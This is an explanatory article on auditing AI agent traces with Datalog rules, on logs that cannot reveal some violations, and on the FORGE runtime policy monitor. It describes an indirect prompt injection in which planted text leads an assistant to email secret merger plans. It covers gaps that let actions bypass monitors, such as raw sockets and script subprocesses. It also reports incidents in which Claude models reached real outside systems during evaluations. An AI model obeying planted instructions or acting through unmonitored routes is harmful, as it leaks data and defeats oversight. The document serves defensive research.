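# Rule violations that agent traces cannot reveal because the relevant state was never recorded

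## What an agent trace records and how rules query it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a file reader or an email client, and reading what they return. Agents act on real files and accounts, often over many steps, so their operators want to know whether they broke any rules. Operators commonly store each run as a structured record, called a trace, and query it with rules much as they would query a database. This works when the trace contains the information a rule checks. But some violations depend on events that were never recorded, such as what a script did after the agent started it, and better rules cannot detect those.

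### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, notes on the environment (the working directory, the sandbox permissions) and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call.

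In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a README file, and the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`. The harness keeps one item with the tool's name, its arguments and a call identifier, and another with the same identifier and the returned text. For `cat`, there is little else to record because the command only prints a file. Other commands can do a great deal that they never print. Bolin notes that tool calls can modify the local environment, so an agent's output includes more than its final message. For a coding agent, the main output is often the code on the user's disk.

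### What goes into the trace

*TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which proposes a database built around agent traces, describes what a trace usually contains. Each message has one of four roles: system for the standing instructions, user for the person's input, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for returned results. Model settings, tool versions, token counts and timings may accompany the messages. Research groups commonly keep this data in JSONL files, which hold one JSON object per line.

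The prompt itself is a poor substitute for such a file because harnesses shorten long prompts by replacing old messages with summaries or cutting tool results. In the production service that Zheng and Yang operate, the harness changed earlier context in ways like these in 80% of sessions. An operator who saved only the last prompt from each of those sessions would miss part of the conversation.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines a trace as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It defines the outcome separately, as the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Even a complete trace records only what passed between the model, the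 harness and the user, not the state of the airline's database.

Operators also differ in what they keep. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found no unified schema for agent traces and few schemas that represent external state changes alongside messages, tool calls and results. The common minimum is roughly the trace used by the monitors in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which contains user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning.

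Even a minimal trace is useful. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a language for checking traces, shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The runs have identical prompts and answers. In one, the agent searched the code and read files before answering, and in the other it retrieved nothing. Someone grading only the answers would miss this difference and score the runs equally, but it is visible in the traces.

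### A run as a set of facts

To query a trace with rules, one first decides which relations it will fill. A relation is a table, a fact is one row of it, and the list of relations and their fields is the schema. A small schema needs only four:

```
Message(id, role, text)
ToolCall(id, tool, args)
ToolResult(call, text)
DependsOn(id, id)
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague, Dana, a summary of the company's customers. The agent reads a file, drafts the summary and sends it. The run becomes these facts:

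```
Message(m1, user, "Email Dana a summary of our customers").
ToolCall(c1, read_file, "customers.csv").
ToolResult(c1, "name, city, spend ...").
Message(m2, assistant, "Most of our customers are in Leeds ...").
ToolCall(c2, send_email, "dana@example.com ...").
ToolResult(c2, "sent").
DependsOn(c1, m1).
DependsOn(m2, m1).
DependsOn(m2, c1).
DependsOn(c2, m2).
```

A tool result has the same identifier as its call, so `c1` refers to both the call that read the file and the text it returned. `DependsOn(m2, c1)` means that `c1` may have influenced message `m2`.

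`DependsOn` differs from the other three because a harness can log messages and calls as they occur, but cannot directly observe which earlier text influenced a model's reply. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rule-based monitor named FORGE, adopts the convention that a reply depends on every message in the history the model received. This deliberately errs on the side of too many links. An extra link may lead the monitor to block a harmless action, whereas a missing one prevents the rules from detecting a real influence.

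### Two rules in Datalog

Datalog is a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. In a Datalog rule the sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Capital letters such as `X` are variables, which can take any value; names in lower case and text in quotation marks are fixed. The following rules flag any email that customer data may have influenced:

```
CustomerData(C) :- ToolCall(C, read_file, "customers.csv").
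CustomerData(X) :- DependsOn(X, Y), CustomerData(Y).
Flag(C)         :- ToolCall(C, send_email, A), CustomerData(C).
```

The middle line is recursive because `CustomerData` appears on both sides of it. A Datalog engine applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. For Dana's email, it first derives `CustomerData(c1)` because `c1` read the customer file. It then derives `CustomerData(m2)` because the draft `m2` depends on `c1`, and `CustomerData(c2)` because the email `c2` depends on `m2`. The last line then produces `Flag(c2)`. The same three lines would have flagged the email even if the agent had passed the data through twenty intermediate drafts.

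This process always stops because the rules only recombine identifiers and values already present in the facts, so they can reach only finitely many conclusions. *Modern Datalog* (2025), a set of lecture notes, adds that applying the rules in any order produces the same set of facts. The blog post *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis* describes a system of five agents and their tools, with about 20 nodes and 35 connections. Well over a hundred paths lead from the entry point to sensitive resources, and two rules of this recursive form cover all of them, including loops. So when a Datalog engine fails to report a violation, its search was complete and the violation did not follow from the rules and facts it had.

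More than one group uses this encoding. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also translates an agent's execution trace into Datalog facts and rules, and it assigns a probability to each starting fact.

Many rules concern something that should have happened and didn't. An operator might require a user's approval before certain tools run:

```
Approved(C) :- DependsOn(C, M), Message(M, user, "approved").
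Flag(C)     :- ToolCall(C, T, A), Protected(T), not Approved(C).
```

`Protected` is a short list that the rule's author supplies, such as `Protected(delete_records)`. The second line flags any `delete_records` call that doesn't depend on a user message with the text "approved". A real rule would accept more than one wording. Palumbo and colleagues use almost the same rule to deny protected calls that lack an approval. The engine works out every `Approved` fact before it applies the `not`, so no later step can overturn the conclusion.

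### The closed-world assumption

Strictly, `not Approved(C)` means that no approval for `C` is among the recorded facts or derivable from them. Reading it as "nobody approved this" requires the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) named in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this assumption, we treat a fact as false if we cannot prove it from the database. In Reiter's example, if an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, we conclude that it does not.

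Databases would be hard to use without the closed-world assumption. Reiter also considers four teachers and three students, with a table of four rows listing who teaches whom. Under ordinary logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach student B returns nothing, because the table contains only positive facts and leaves every other pairing unknown. Someone would have to add the eight negative facts by hand to get the expected answer, and in a realistic database the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption removes the need to add them by treating every pairing missing from the table as false.

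Reiter states that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline knows its own timetable, so the condition holds there, but an agent trace is much less likely to meet it. If a manager approves a deletion by telephone, no `Approved` fact exists, and the rule flags an action that the manager approved. That error is a nuisance, but it tends to be discovered, because someone investigates the flag and finds the manager.

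The opposite error, a missed violation, is harder to notice because it produces no flag to investigate. Suppose a rule flags uploads of customer data to outside servers, and an agent makes such an upload but the trace contains no fact recording it. The rule derives nothing. An operator who concludes from the empty result that no upload occurred is also making the closed-world assumption, even though the rule contains no `not`.

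### The report.py example

A very small run can produce that error. A user asks for the monthly report. The agent calls the tool `run_script` on `report.py`, a file that was already on the machine and that the agent never opens. The tool returns "report saved", and the agent tells the user that the report is ready.

In run A, the script formats the month's figures and saves them as a report. Before run B, someone changes the script so that it also uploads `customers.csv` to a server outside the company, without printing anything about the upload.

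| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded call | `run_script` on `report.py` | `run_script` on `report.py` |
| Recorded result | "report saved" | "report saved" |
| Files the script reads | monthly figures | monthly figures and `customers.csv` |
| Network activity | none | upload to an outside server |

Only the first two rows of the table reach the trace. Under the four-relation schema both runs yield this set of facts:

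```
Message(m1, user, "Make the monthly report").
ToolCall(c1, run_script, "report.py").
ToolResult(c1, "report saved").
Message(m2, assistant, "The report is ready").
DependsOn(c1, m1).
DependsOn(m2, m1).
DependsOn(m2, c1).
```

The company's rule is that customer data must not leave its systems. Run B breaks it and run A does not, whatever the agent knew or intended. The `CustomerData` rules derive nothing in either run, because the script opened the customer file itself and the agent never called `read_file` on it. A stricter operator could flag every use of `run_script`, but that would flag run A as well. Any other rule over these facts must also treat the two runs alike, because its input is the same for both. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a mechanism cannot reliably separate histories that look the same in its view. A trace with timings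 might show run B taking slightly longer, but a busy disk could have the same effect.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) provides notation for this failure. For an action *a*, Req(*a*) is the set of protected effects that the action requests, as verified by a monitor, and Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set it produces when it runs in state *S*. A monitor that judges requests is reliable only while Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*), meaning that the action produces no protected effects beyond those it requested. Suppose a monitor treats the call to `report.py` as a request to save one file. The condition then holds in run A but fails in run B, because the upload was not part of the request. The effects differ because *S* differs between the runs, specifically in the contents of the script on disk, which the trace does not record.

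### Missing state, unread text and faulty rules

Rules also miss violations for more ordinary reasons, and small changes to the examples show how to tell these apart from run B.

Suppose the altered script had printed "uploaded customers.csv" after "report saved". The harness would have stored those words in `ToolResult`, and the rules above would have missed the upload because none of them examines the text of results. But the operator could still find it months later by searching the stored text or having a language model read it. The operator could also find upload code in a script that the agent wrote through a file-writing tool, provided that the trace keeps the tool's arguments, which would include the code. Free text is hard to check with formal rules, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats policies that depend on the meaning of such text as beyond its structural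 checks. Zheng and Yang propose building language model calls into the query language to judge that meaning.

A faulty rule can miss a violation even when every relevant fact is stored in a relation. If the email check were written without recursion, it would flag an email only if the email depended directly on a call that read `customers.csv`. It would miss the violation in Dana's case, where the email depends on that call through the draft `m2`. Correcting the rule and running it again over the same facts would reveal the violation. Palumbo and colleagues treat the policy's correctness as a separate responsibility of its author, because enforcement cannot supply a condition that the author left out.

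In run B as first described, the operator cannot find the upload by rewriting the rules or rereading the whole trace, because no instrumentation recorded the script's file access or network traffic in the trace while it ran. Such instrumentation has to be in place before the run starts.

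## Why no query can recover state that was never recorded

No rule could distinguish run A from run B in the report.py example, because both runs left the same seven facts in the log. More generally, no query in any language can distinguish a violating run from a compliant one if both leave the same log.

### Two histories, one log

Let *h* be a history, meaning everything that happened in a run. The projection π maps a history to the part that the log keeps. Let V(*h*) be "yes" if the history violates the rule and "no" if it doesn't. A query *q* is a function of the log alone, so its answer for a run is *q*(π(*h*)).

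Runs A and B of `report.py` leave the same trace, π(A) = π(B), so any query *q* returns the same answer for both. But only run B broke the rule (V(A) is "no" and V(B) is "yes"), because its script uploaded `customers.csv` as well as saving a report. The answer from *q* must therefore be wrong for one of the two runs.

Chen and colleagues define this relation for Cordon, their system for holding back an agent's side effects until it has checked them. For a mechanism M, they write π<sub>M</sub>(H<sub>≤t</sub>) for the part of history H that M can see by time *t*. Two histories are indistinguishable to M when their projections are equal:

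H ≡<sub>M</sub> H′ ⟺ π<sub>M</sub>(H) = π<sub>M</sub>(H′)

A monitor that must decide before an action takes effect has less information than an auditor does the next day, so the time of the check matters. Two runs can look alike when the agent calls a tool and differ once the result comes back. Runs A and B still look alike after the agent's last message, so waiting doesn't make it possible to tell them apart.

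Conversely, suppose that all possible histories that would leave the same log have the same verdict under the rule. Then a query *q* that returns the shared verdict for each log is right about every run. A correct *q* therefore exists exactly when no two histories with different verdicts leave the same log.

Even when a rule fails this test, many traces can still show whether it was broken. If the agent itself emails `customers.csv` to an outsider, every history that could have produced the trace contains that email, so the trace proves the violation. The answer is uncertain only when some of the histories that could have produced a trace break the rule and others don't.

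The test also depends on which histories are possible. If the operator knows that the machine running report.py has no network connection, Run B cannot happen, and the same seven facts prove compliance. The operator reaches this verdict with the same query by adding a fact from outside the log, so the verdict is only as reliable as that fact.

### Recursion, stronger languages, AI judges and chance

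Recursion lets a rule follow a chain of any length, but only if every link was recorded. In run B, the data went from the file to the outside server through the script's process. The trace contains no facts about the file, the process or the server, so a recursive rule has no link to start from.

A program in a general-purpose language can count, parse and simulate in ways that Datalog cannot, but it starts from the same seven facts. The rule depends on what report.py contained when the agent started it. A program could open the current copy on disk, but that copy would be a second input besides the log, and it could be misleading because someone may have restored the original script after run B.

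A language model acting as a judge can read free text and has general knowledge, for example about how often reporting scripts open network connections. But it has the same knowledge when it reads the traces of run A and run B, so that knowledge cannot help it tell the runs apart. Questioning the agent afterwards also fails because the agent never opened the script and its context is identical in both runs, so it has no basis for answering differently.

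Language models also sample their output, so a judge may flag a trace on one reading and pass it on the next. Runs A and B share the same log, so a detector flags each with the same probability *p*. It raises a false alarm on run A with probability *p* and misses run B with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is. A detector that ignored the log and tossed a weighted coin would do equally well. Taking a majority vote over a hundred readings changes *p* but not the sum.

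### What probabilities and clues can add

An operator may be content with a probability. Suppose 10,000 runs left the same log and 200 of them (2%) violated the rule. The table shows the average results of three policies.

| Policy | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no runs | 200 | 0 | no flags |
| Flag half at random | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
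| Flag every run | 0 | 9,800 | 2% |

The first policy gives the right verdict on 98% of runs but finds no violations. Raising *p* produces more flags without making them more accurate, since the detector flags 10,000*p* runs, of which 200*p*, or 2%, are violations. Flagging every run is better than flagging none if a missed violation does more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. That calculation may be sensible, but it treats all 10,000 runs alike.

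The 2% figure also has to come from outside the log, because nobody could work it out from 10,000 identical records. Someone would have to check a sample of the runs by other means, such as capturing their network traffic. The probabilistic Datalog system in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* can carry such figures through a set of rules, but a person or another program must supply them.

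Suppose the harness also records how long each script took. Uploading a file takes time, so 90% of the violating runs last more than three seconds. So do 10% of the compliant runs, because the disk is sometimes busy. That makes 180 violating and 980 compliant slow runs, so about 16% of slow runs are violations. Among the fast runs, the share is 20 in 8,840, or about 0.2%. An investigator who examines the slow runs first will find violations nearly eight times as often as one who picks runs at random.

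Recording the duration helps, but it doesn't settle any individual case. It splits one mixed group of histories into two smaller groups, both still mixed, so the original argument applies to each.

Further clues can raise the probability of a violation, but a clue proves one only if it never occurs in a compliant run. A slow run multiplies the odds of a violation by nine, because slowness is nine times as common in violating runs as in compliant ones. If the clues were independent, a second clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 62%, and a third to about 94%. Clues often aren't independent, though. A busy disk that slows the script may also delay the next tool call, and counting both delays would overstate the evidence. Whoever altered the script could also remove the timing clue by starting the upload in the background after the script returns.

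An operator can also be wrong about which histories are possible, as Anthropic was when it tested its models on practice networks meant to have no outside connection. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The transcripts did hold clues that the targets were real. When separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, read the tool results from its run one at a time, they judged 79% of them likely to have come from real systems. But practice networks imitate real ones on purpose, so a realistic target can appear in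 either kind of run. Traffic logs from the edge of the test network and a list of the machines that belonged to the exercise would have separated real targets from simulated ones more directly. The prompts included no such list, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. To find affected runs afterwards, Anthropic searched transcripts for signs such as public IP addresses. The first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. A later one covered about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a Claude model for review, and found the same four incidents. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that the network was simulated.

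### How negation changes the errors

When a log lacks some facts, the kind of error that results depends on whether the rules use negation.

Let D<sub>full</sub> be the set of all true facts that the schema has room for, and let D<sub>log</sub> be the subset that the instrumentation recorded. Datalog without negation is monotone, which means that adding facts can add conclusions but never remove them:

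D<sub>log</sub> ⊆ D<sub>full</sub> implies *q*(D<sub>log</sub>) ⊆ *q*(D<sub>full</sub>)

Any flag the engine derives from the log would therefore also follow from the full set of facts, so missing facts can hide a violation but cannot cause a false alarm. For example, the rules flagged Dana's email because it depended on the customer file. If the log had lost the fact that the agent read that file, those rules would not have flagged the email. The guarantee against false alarms requires the recorded facts to be true, which is one of two conditions that Palumbo and colleagues place on their own monitor.

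Rules with negation have no such guarantee. Suppose a company keeps a table of approvals and a table of approvals that managers later withdrew:

```
Valid(C) :- Approved(C), not Revoked(C).
Flag(C)  :- ToolCall(C, T, A), Protected(T), not Valid(C).
```

An approval is valid unless someone has revoked it, and the second rule flags any protected call without a valid approval. An approval given by telephone causes a false alarm here, as it did under the earlier approval rule, but other gaps have different effects:

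| Missing fact | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ToolCall` | The agent deleted records without approval | Missed violation |
| `Approved` | A manager approved the deletion by telephone | False alarm |
| `Revoked` | A manager withdrew the approval by telephone | Missed violation |

The effect of a missing fact depends on how many times `not` stands between that fact and the flag. `ToolCall` has none, so a missing `ToolCall` fact can only remove a flag. `Approved` has one, so a missing approval can only add a flag. `Revoked` has two, which cancel out, so a missing revocation can only remove a flag. If a set of rules uses the same relation under both an even and an odd number of `not`s, a missing fact can cause either error.

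An operator can work this out from the rules alone, before any run, and use it to decide where reliable logging matters most. In this example, a company that worries mainly about unauthorised deletions should record withdrawals more carefully than approvals.

### When a log determines the answer

Database researchers have studied this problem as query determinacy. A view is a table computed from other tables, often to give someone access to part of a database. Here the complete history is a database D, the log is a view V(D), and the rule is a query Q over D. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, in *Views and Queries*, say that V determines Q if, for all databases D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>, V(D<sub>1</sub>) = V(D<sub>2</sub>) implies Q(D<sub>1</sub>) = Q(D<sub>2</sub>). This is the earlier condition that histories with the same log must get the same verdict. They point out that the same question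 arises in reverse in privacy work, where a database owner wants to ensure that the public views do not determine a secret answer.

Determinacy can fail even when the log contains every event. Suppose the complete database records which process read each file and which process sent data to each host, and the rule looks for a process that did both:

```
Leak(P) :- Read(P, "customers.csv"), Sent(P, H), Outside(H).
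```

To save space, the log drops process identifiers and keeps only a list of the files read and a list of the hosts contacted. In one history, a single process reads `customers.csv` and sends its contents to an outside host. In another, one process reads the file and an unrelated updater contacts the same host. Both histories produce the same two lists, but only the first contains a leak. The instrumentation observed both the read and the contact, but the leak can't be identified from the log because the process identifiers that connected them are missing.

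When a log determines the answer, some function of the log computes it, but that function may need a stronger language than the one the rule was written in. A conjunctive query is a single Datalog rule without recursion or negation. Nash and colleagues constructed conjunctive views that determine a conjunctive query even though adding facts to the views can remove answers from the query. No negation-free rule over those views can compute the query, because adding facts never removes answers from such a rule. A stronger language can recover the answer in cases like this, but not for report.py, where the log doesn't determine the answer.

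The computation can also be impractical. *On monotonic determinacy and rewritability for recursive queries and views* (Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues, 2020) proves this for queries and views written in Datalog. For any primitive recursive time limit, including a tower of exponentials of any fixed height, some queries have answers that the views determine but that take longer than the limit to compute. These cases are artificial, but they show that a log can contain enough information for a verdict that would take too long to compute.

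No general tool can take any logging schema and any rule and correctly report, before deployment, whether the log would settle the rule. Nash and colleagues proved that determinacy is undecidable for queries in first-order logic, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. They proved the same for unions of conjunctive queries, which are sets of non-recursive, negation-free rules with a common conclusion, but left open the case of single conjunctive queries. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) proved that this case is also undecidable for databases that may be infinite, and Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2016), in *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm*, proved the same for finite databases, the case that matters for logs.

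Benedikt and colleagues examine a stricter condition called monotonic determinacy, under which adding facts to the view may add answers but never remove them. Whether a Datalog query meets this condition is undecidable, even with one fixed view that exposes a single relation. The problem becomes decidable under some restrictions. For example, if the rule is a single conjunctive query, an algorithm can check whether it meets the condition for any Datalog views, although this may take doubly exponential time.

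These results rule out a universal checker, but people can still analyse a particular schema. One pair of histories like A and B is enough to show that a log is insufficient, and a program can search larger and larger finite databases until it finds such a pair. If the log is sufficient, the search never ends, so someone has to prove sufficiency, usually by rewriting the rule to use only relations in the log.

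### Unknown as a third verdict

A Datalog engine under the closed-world assumption reports either a violation or nothing. Nash and colleagues describe a more cautious way to read an insufficient log. The certain answers for a log E are those that hold in every database that could have produced it:

cert<sub>Q</sub>(E) = ⋂ { Q(D) : V(D) = E }

A log proves a violation if every history that could have produced it breaks the rule, and proves compliance if none does. If only some do, the verdict is unknown. In the example with two lists, the verdict is unknown when the log contains `customers.csv` and an outside host. A complete log without any outside host proves compliance, because no process can have sent the file out.

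*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) applies similar reasoning to rules about why someone used data. Its auditing algorithm checks whether any behaviour that fits the stated purpose could have produced the log. If none could, the auditor can conclude that the person broke a rule that allows only that purpose, or obeyed a rule that forbids it. If some behaviour could, the test doesn't show whether the person obeyed either kind of rule.

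*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an auditing procedure that handles unknown verdicts. It treats a log as making each basic statement in a policy true, false or unknown. Its algorithm, `reduce`, checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy containing the conditions still to be checked. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) describes the algorithm's implementation and evaluation.

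Garg and colleagues give an example from HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. A hospital may send a patient's health information to someone else only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented beforehand. Suppose the log shows that a hospital sent a patient's medical history to the patient's doctor, with the purpose labelled "surgery". A program can confirm the transmission, the label and the doctor's role, but in their formalisation a person must decide whether surgery counts as treatment. If the log is known to contain every consent and this patient gave none, the residual policy is "surgery counts as treatment". If some consents may be missing, the residual policy is "surgery counts as treatment, or the patient consented beforehand".

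Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always terminates and that the residual policy contains only statements whose truth the log does not determine. They also proved that any later extension of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one, so the auditor can keep only the residual policy without losing anything. For the 84 HIPAA clauses on transmitting information, they estimated that the algorithm could automatically settle every basic statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the basic statements in another 24.

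Some unknowns in their setting go away with time. One policy gives a records department 30 days to answer a patient's request, so on day ten nobody can yet say whether it has complied. Another hospital department may hold a log that the auditor has not yet merged. But if no one observed the script's activity in run B, whether it sent `customers.csv` to an outside host stays unknown unless another record turns up, such as a company firewall log.

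The operator must write the rule in terms of what happened in the environment to get even that residual question. The original `CustomerData` rules refer only to relations in the trace, so the engine returns an empty result with no sign that anything is missing. The `Leak` rule refers to file reads and network transfers. If the operator declares that the trace has no complete record of either, the engine can return "unknown" for the same run.

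The declaration has to cover each relation separately, because one complete relation can be enough for a verdict. If a complete firewall log shows that the script made no outside connection, the `Leak` rule is false no matter what the script read. If the log shows a connection, the remaining question is whether the script read `customers.csv`.

Logs can also contradict each other. A firewall may record a transfer that is absent from the server's own log. An auditor who accepts a fact whenever either log contains it will miss fewer transfers. The same policy is risky for approvals, because a false approval in one log would hide a violation. The auditor can instead mark the disputed fact as unknown until someone finds out which log failed.

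Unknown verdicts can leave many questions to resolve. If the operator has no record of what scripts do, every `run_script` call leaves a residual question, which in the earlier example means 10,000 questions for 200 violations. But each question includes the missing fact to look for, so the operator can see what to instrument to answer it in future runs.

### Rules that no single run can settle

Some rules can't be checked from the log of a single run, even if the log is perfect. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) describes such rules. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, so an auditor can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so it applies to all the runs a system could produce, taken together. For example, no single run can show whether a system meets a limit on its average response time over all runs.

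Noninterference, the standard example from security, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. For a deterministic system, this means that any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs were.

Suppose a customer-support agent can read a confidential note about each customer's finances, and a customer asks for a discount. The note mentions debts, and the agent refuses. The agent might refuse everybody, or it might refuse only customers whose notes mention debts, in which case the refusal reveals something about the note. The request, note and refusal can be identical in both cases, so even a perfect record of them cannot show which kind of agent the company has. That depends on what the agent would have done with a different note, which someone can find out only by running the system again or analysing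 how it works.

An auditor can refute noninterference in a deterministic system with two runs if changing the note, but not the request, changes the reply. Language models usually sample their replies, so the auditor has to compare how often each reply occurs over many runs. Anthropic's investigators used this method to learn which evidence influenced their models. They replayed part of one transcript, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website, and measured how often the model went on to interact with the site. It did so in about 69% of replays of the original transcript and about 67% when they added evidence that the company was real. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%. The investigators could not have found that difference from the original transcript alone.

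Monitors that work on a single run therefore have to check a stricter rule than noninterference. One way is to use the `DependsOn` convention, under which a reply depends on every message the model received. A rule against sending confidential data to customers then flags the support agent's refusal because the agent had read the note. It also flags the agent that refuses everybody, although the note made no difference to that agent's reply.

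## FORGE: a Datalog monitor and the actions outside its instrumentation

To stop violations rather than find them afterwards, an operator needs the relevant facts before each action runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026; first posted as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*) describes FORGE, a monitor that holds each tool call until a Datalog policy allows it. The paper also proves that no forbidden action gets past the monitor if the instrumentation around it meets two conditions.

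### How FORGE checks an action

A FORGE policy can use event facts, such as `ToolCall`, and provenance facts, such as `DependsOn`. It can also use domain facts, which come from other sources, such as a staff directory that lists who manages whom or a classifier that labels a file as secret.

FORGE builds a graph of events and their dependencies by wrapping the methods in the agent's software that produce messages. Before the software calls the language model, the wrapper looks up the identifier of every message in the conversation history. After the call, it gives the reply a new identifier and adds an edge between the reply and each of those messages. The rest of the program receives the reply only after the graph contains these entries. A user's message has no cause inside the system, so FORGE links it to the latest message the user could see, which Palumbo and colleagues call a convention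 and not a causal claim.

FORGE also replaces the function that runs tools. A tool call then goes through these steps:

1. The wrapper holds the call and turns the tool's name, its arguments and the calling agent into facts.
2. It finds the model reply that requested the call and traces back through the graph to every event the call depends on.
3. It sends a query to the policy engine, with credentials that identify the caller. The engine waits until its own copy of the graph includes all of those events.
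4. The engine applies the rules. It permits the call only if it can derive `Allow` for it and cannot derive `Deny`.
5. The wrapper either runs the tool or returns a refusal in the form of a tool error, usually with advice on how to comply.

### An email prompted by an outside document

In one test, an assistant could read files and send email. The user asked it to summarise any conflicts of interest at XYZ Corp, an outside company. The file on XYZ contained the answer, followed by a fake system update with instructions to email top-secret merger plans to an "auditor" at XYZ and a claim that the head of security had approved the address. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

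One policy blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted and secret material may have influenced it. In simplified form:

```
Tainted(X)   :- FromOutside(X).
Tainted(X)   :- DependsOn(X, Y), Tainted(Y).
HasSecret(X) :- FromSecretFile(X).
HasSecret(X) :- DependsOn(X, Y), HasSecret(Y).
Deny(A)      :- ToolCall(A, send_email, Args), External(A),
                Tainted(A), HasSecret(A).
```

Suppose the assistant obeys the planted text. It has read the XYZ file, which gave a result `r1` that a domain function labels `FromOutside`, and the merger plans, which gave a result `r2` labelled `FromSecretFile`. The model's next reply requests the email. That reply depends on `r1` and `r2` because both were in the model's history, and the email call `a1` depends on the reply, so the engine derives `Tainted(a1)` and `HasSecret(a1)`. Because the address is outside the company, the engine also derives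 `Deny(a1)`, and the email tool never runs.

Palumbo and colleagues ran five trials with GPT-4.1-mini. When only a prompt told the assistant not to leak data, it sent the plans every time. With the policy in place, it made six attempts over the five trials, and FORGE blocked them all. In five harmless trials, the assistant could still email a summary of a quarterly report to a colleague with clearance. This is a small test of one scenario, but it shows that the rules can block a leak without recognising the planted text as an attack, provided that the two labels are on the files and an unbroken chain of edges connects the files to the email.

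### The guarantee and its two conditions

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that, under complete mediation and faithful observation, actions that violate the policy cannot execute. Complete mediation means that every action the policy covers passes through the monitor before it takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts given to the rules correctly describe what the rules are about.

Their proof makes faithful observation precise. Let σ<sub>t</sub> be the facts supplied at step *t*, σ\*<sub>t</sub> the facts that are actually true, and *v*<sub>t</sub> the proposed action. Among the facts that could affect the verdict, every supplied fact must be true and every true fact must be supplied. Then, for policy P,

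authorize<sub>P</sub>(σ<sub>t</sub>, *v*<sub>t</sub>) = authorize<sub>P</sub>(σ\*<sub>t</sub>, *v*<sub>t</sub>)

so the monitor gives the verdict it would have given with perfect knowledge. The requirement to supply every relevant true fact is what entitles the engine to treat a missing fact as false. FORGE relies on the closed-world assumption like any Datalog system, but makes it an explicit duty of whoever builds the instrumentation. sasylabs' *Securing AI agents*, the project's plain-language account, divides the work slightly differently. Its authors ask whether every action with a side effect reaches the monitor, and whether the monitor then decides as the policy specifies. An engineer can check each separately.

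Complete mediation fails when an action takes a route that FORGE doesn't wrap. FORGE wraps the tool-running functions of several agent frameworks, including LangChain, and the request methods of two Python web libraries. Suppose the assistant calls a backup tool that opens a raw network socket and copies the merger plans to an outside server. FORGE checks the call to the backup tool but not the transfer. The graph may correctly show that the agent had read secret material, but the engine isn't triggered to apply a rule about sending it. Palumbo and colleagues place raw sockets and direct input and output outside FORGE's scope.

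The report.py example has the same gap. FORGE would check the `run_script` call, but the script runs as a separate process, so wrappers in the agent's process do not intercept its upload. In run B, that upload would break the company's rule against sending out customer data. The theorem would still hold, because it covers only proposed actions of the recorded kinds, and the upload was not one of them.

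Other designs put the checkpoint below the tool call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts system calls while a tool runs, and *Kairos* (2026) describes one that checks the agent's input and output at the host machine.

Faithful observation can fail even if every action reaches the monitor. A method may start several tasks at once, and those tasks may emit messages that no wrapper covers. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may then decide from an incomplete graph. If one such task supplied the merger plans, the engine would check the email but could not derive `HasSecret`, so it would let the email go out.

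Shared memory is another source of unrecorded influence. OpenClaw, a personal assistant framework, lets one agent serve several people through different channels while keeping a common memory. Health details from someone's private chat can resurface when their manager asks about scheduling. Palumbo and colleagues removed the shared memory by splitting the assistant into four agents that keep separate files and can communicate only through one tool, which FORGE checks.

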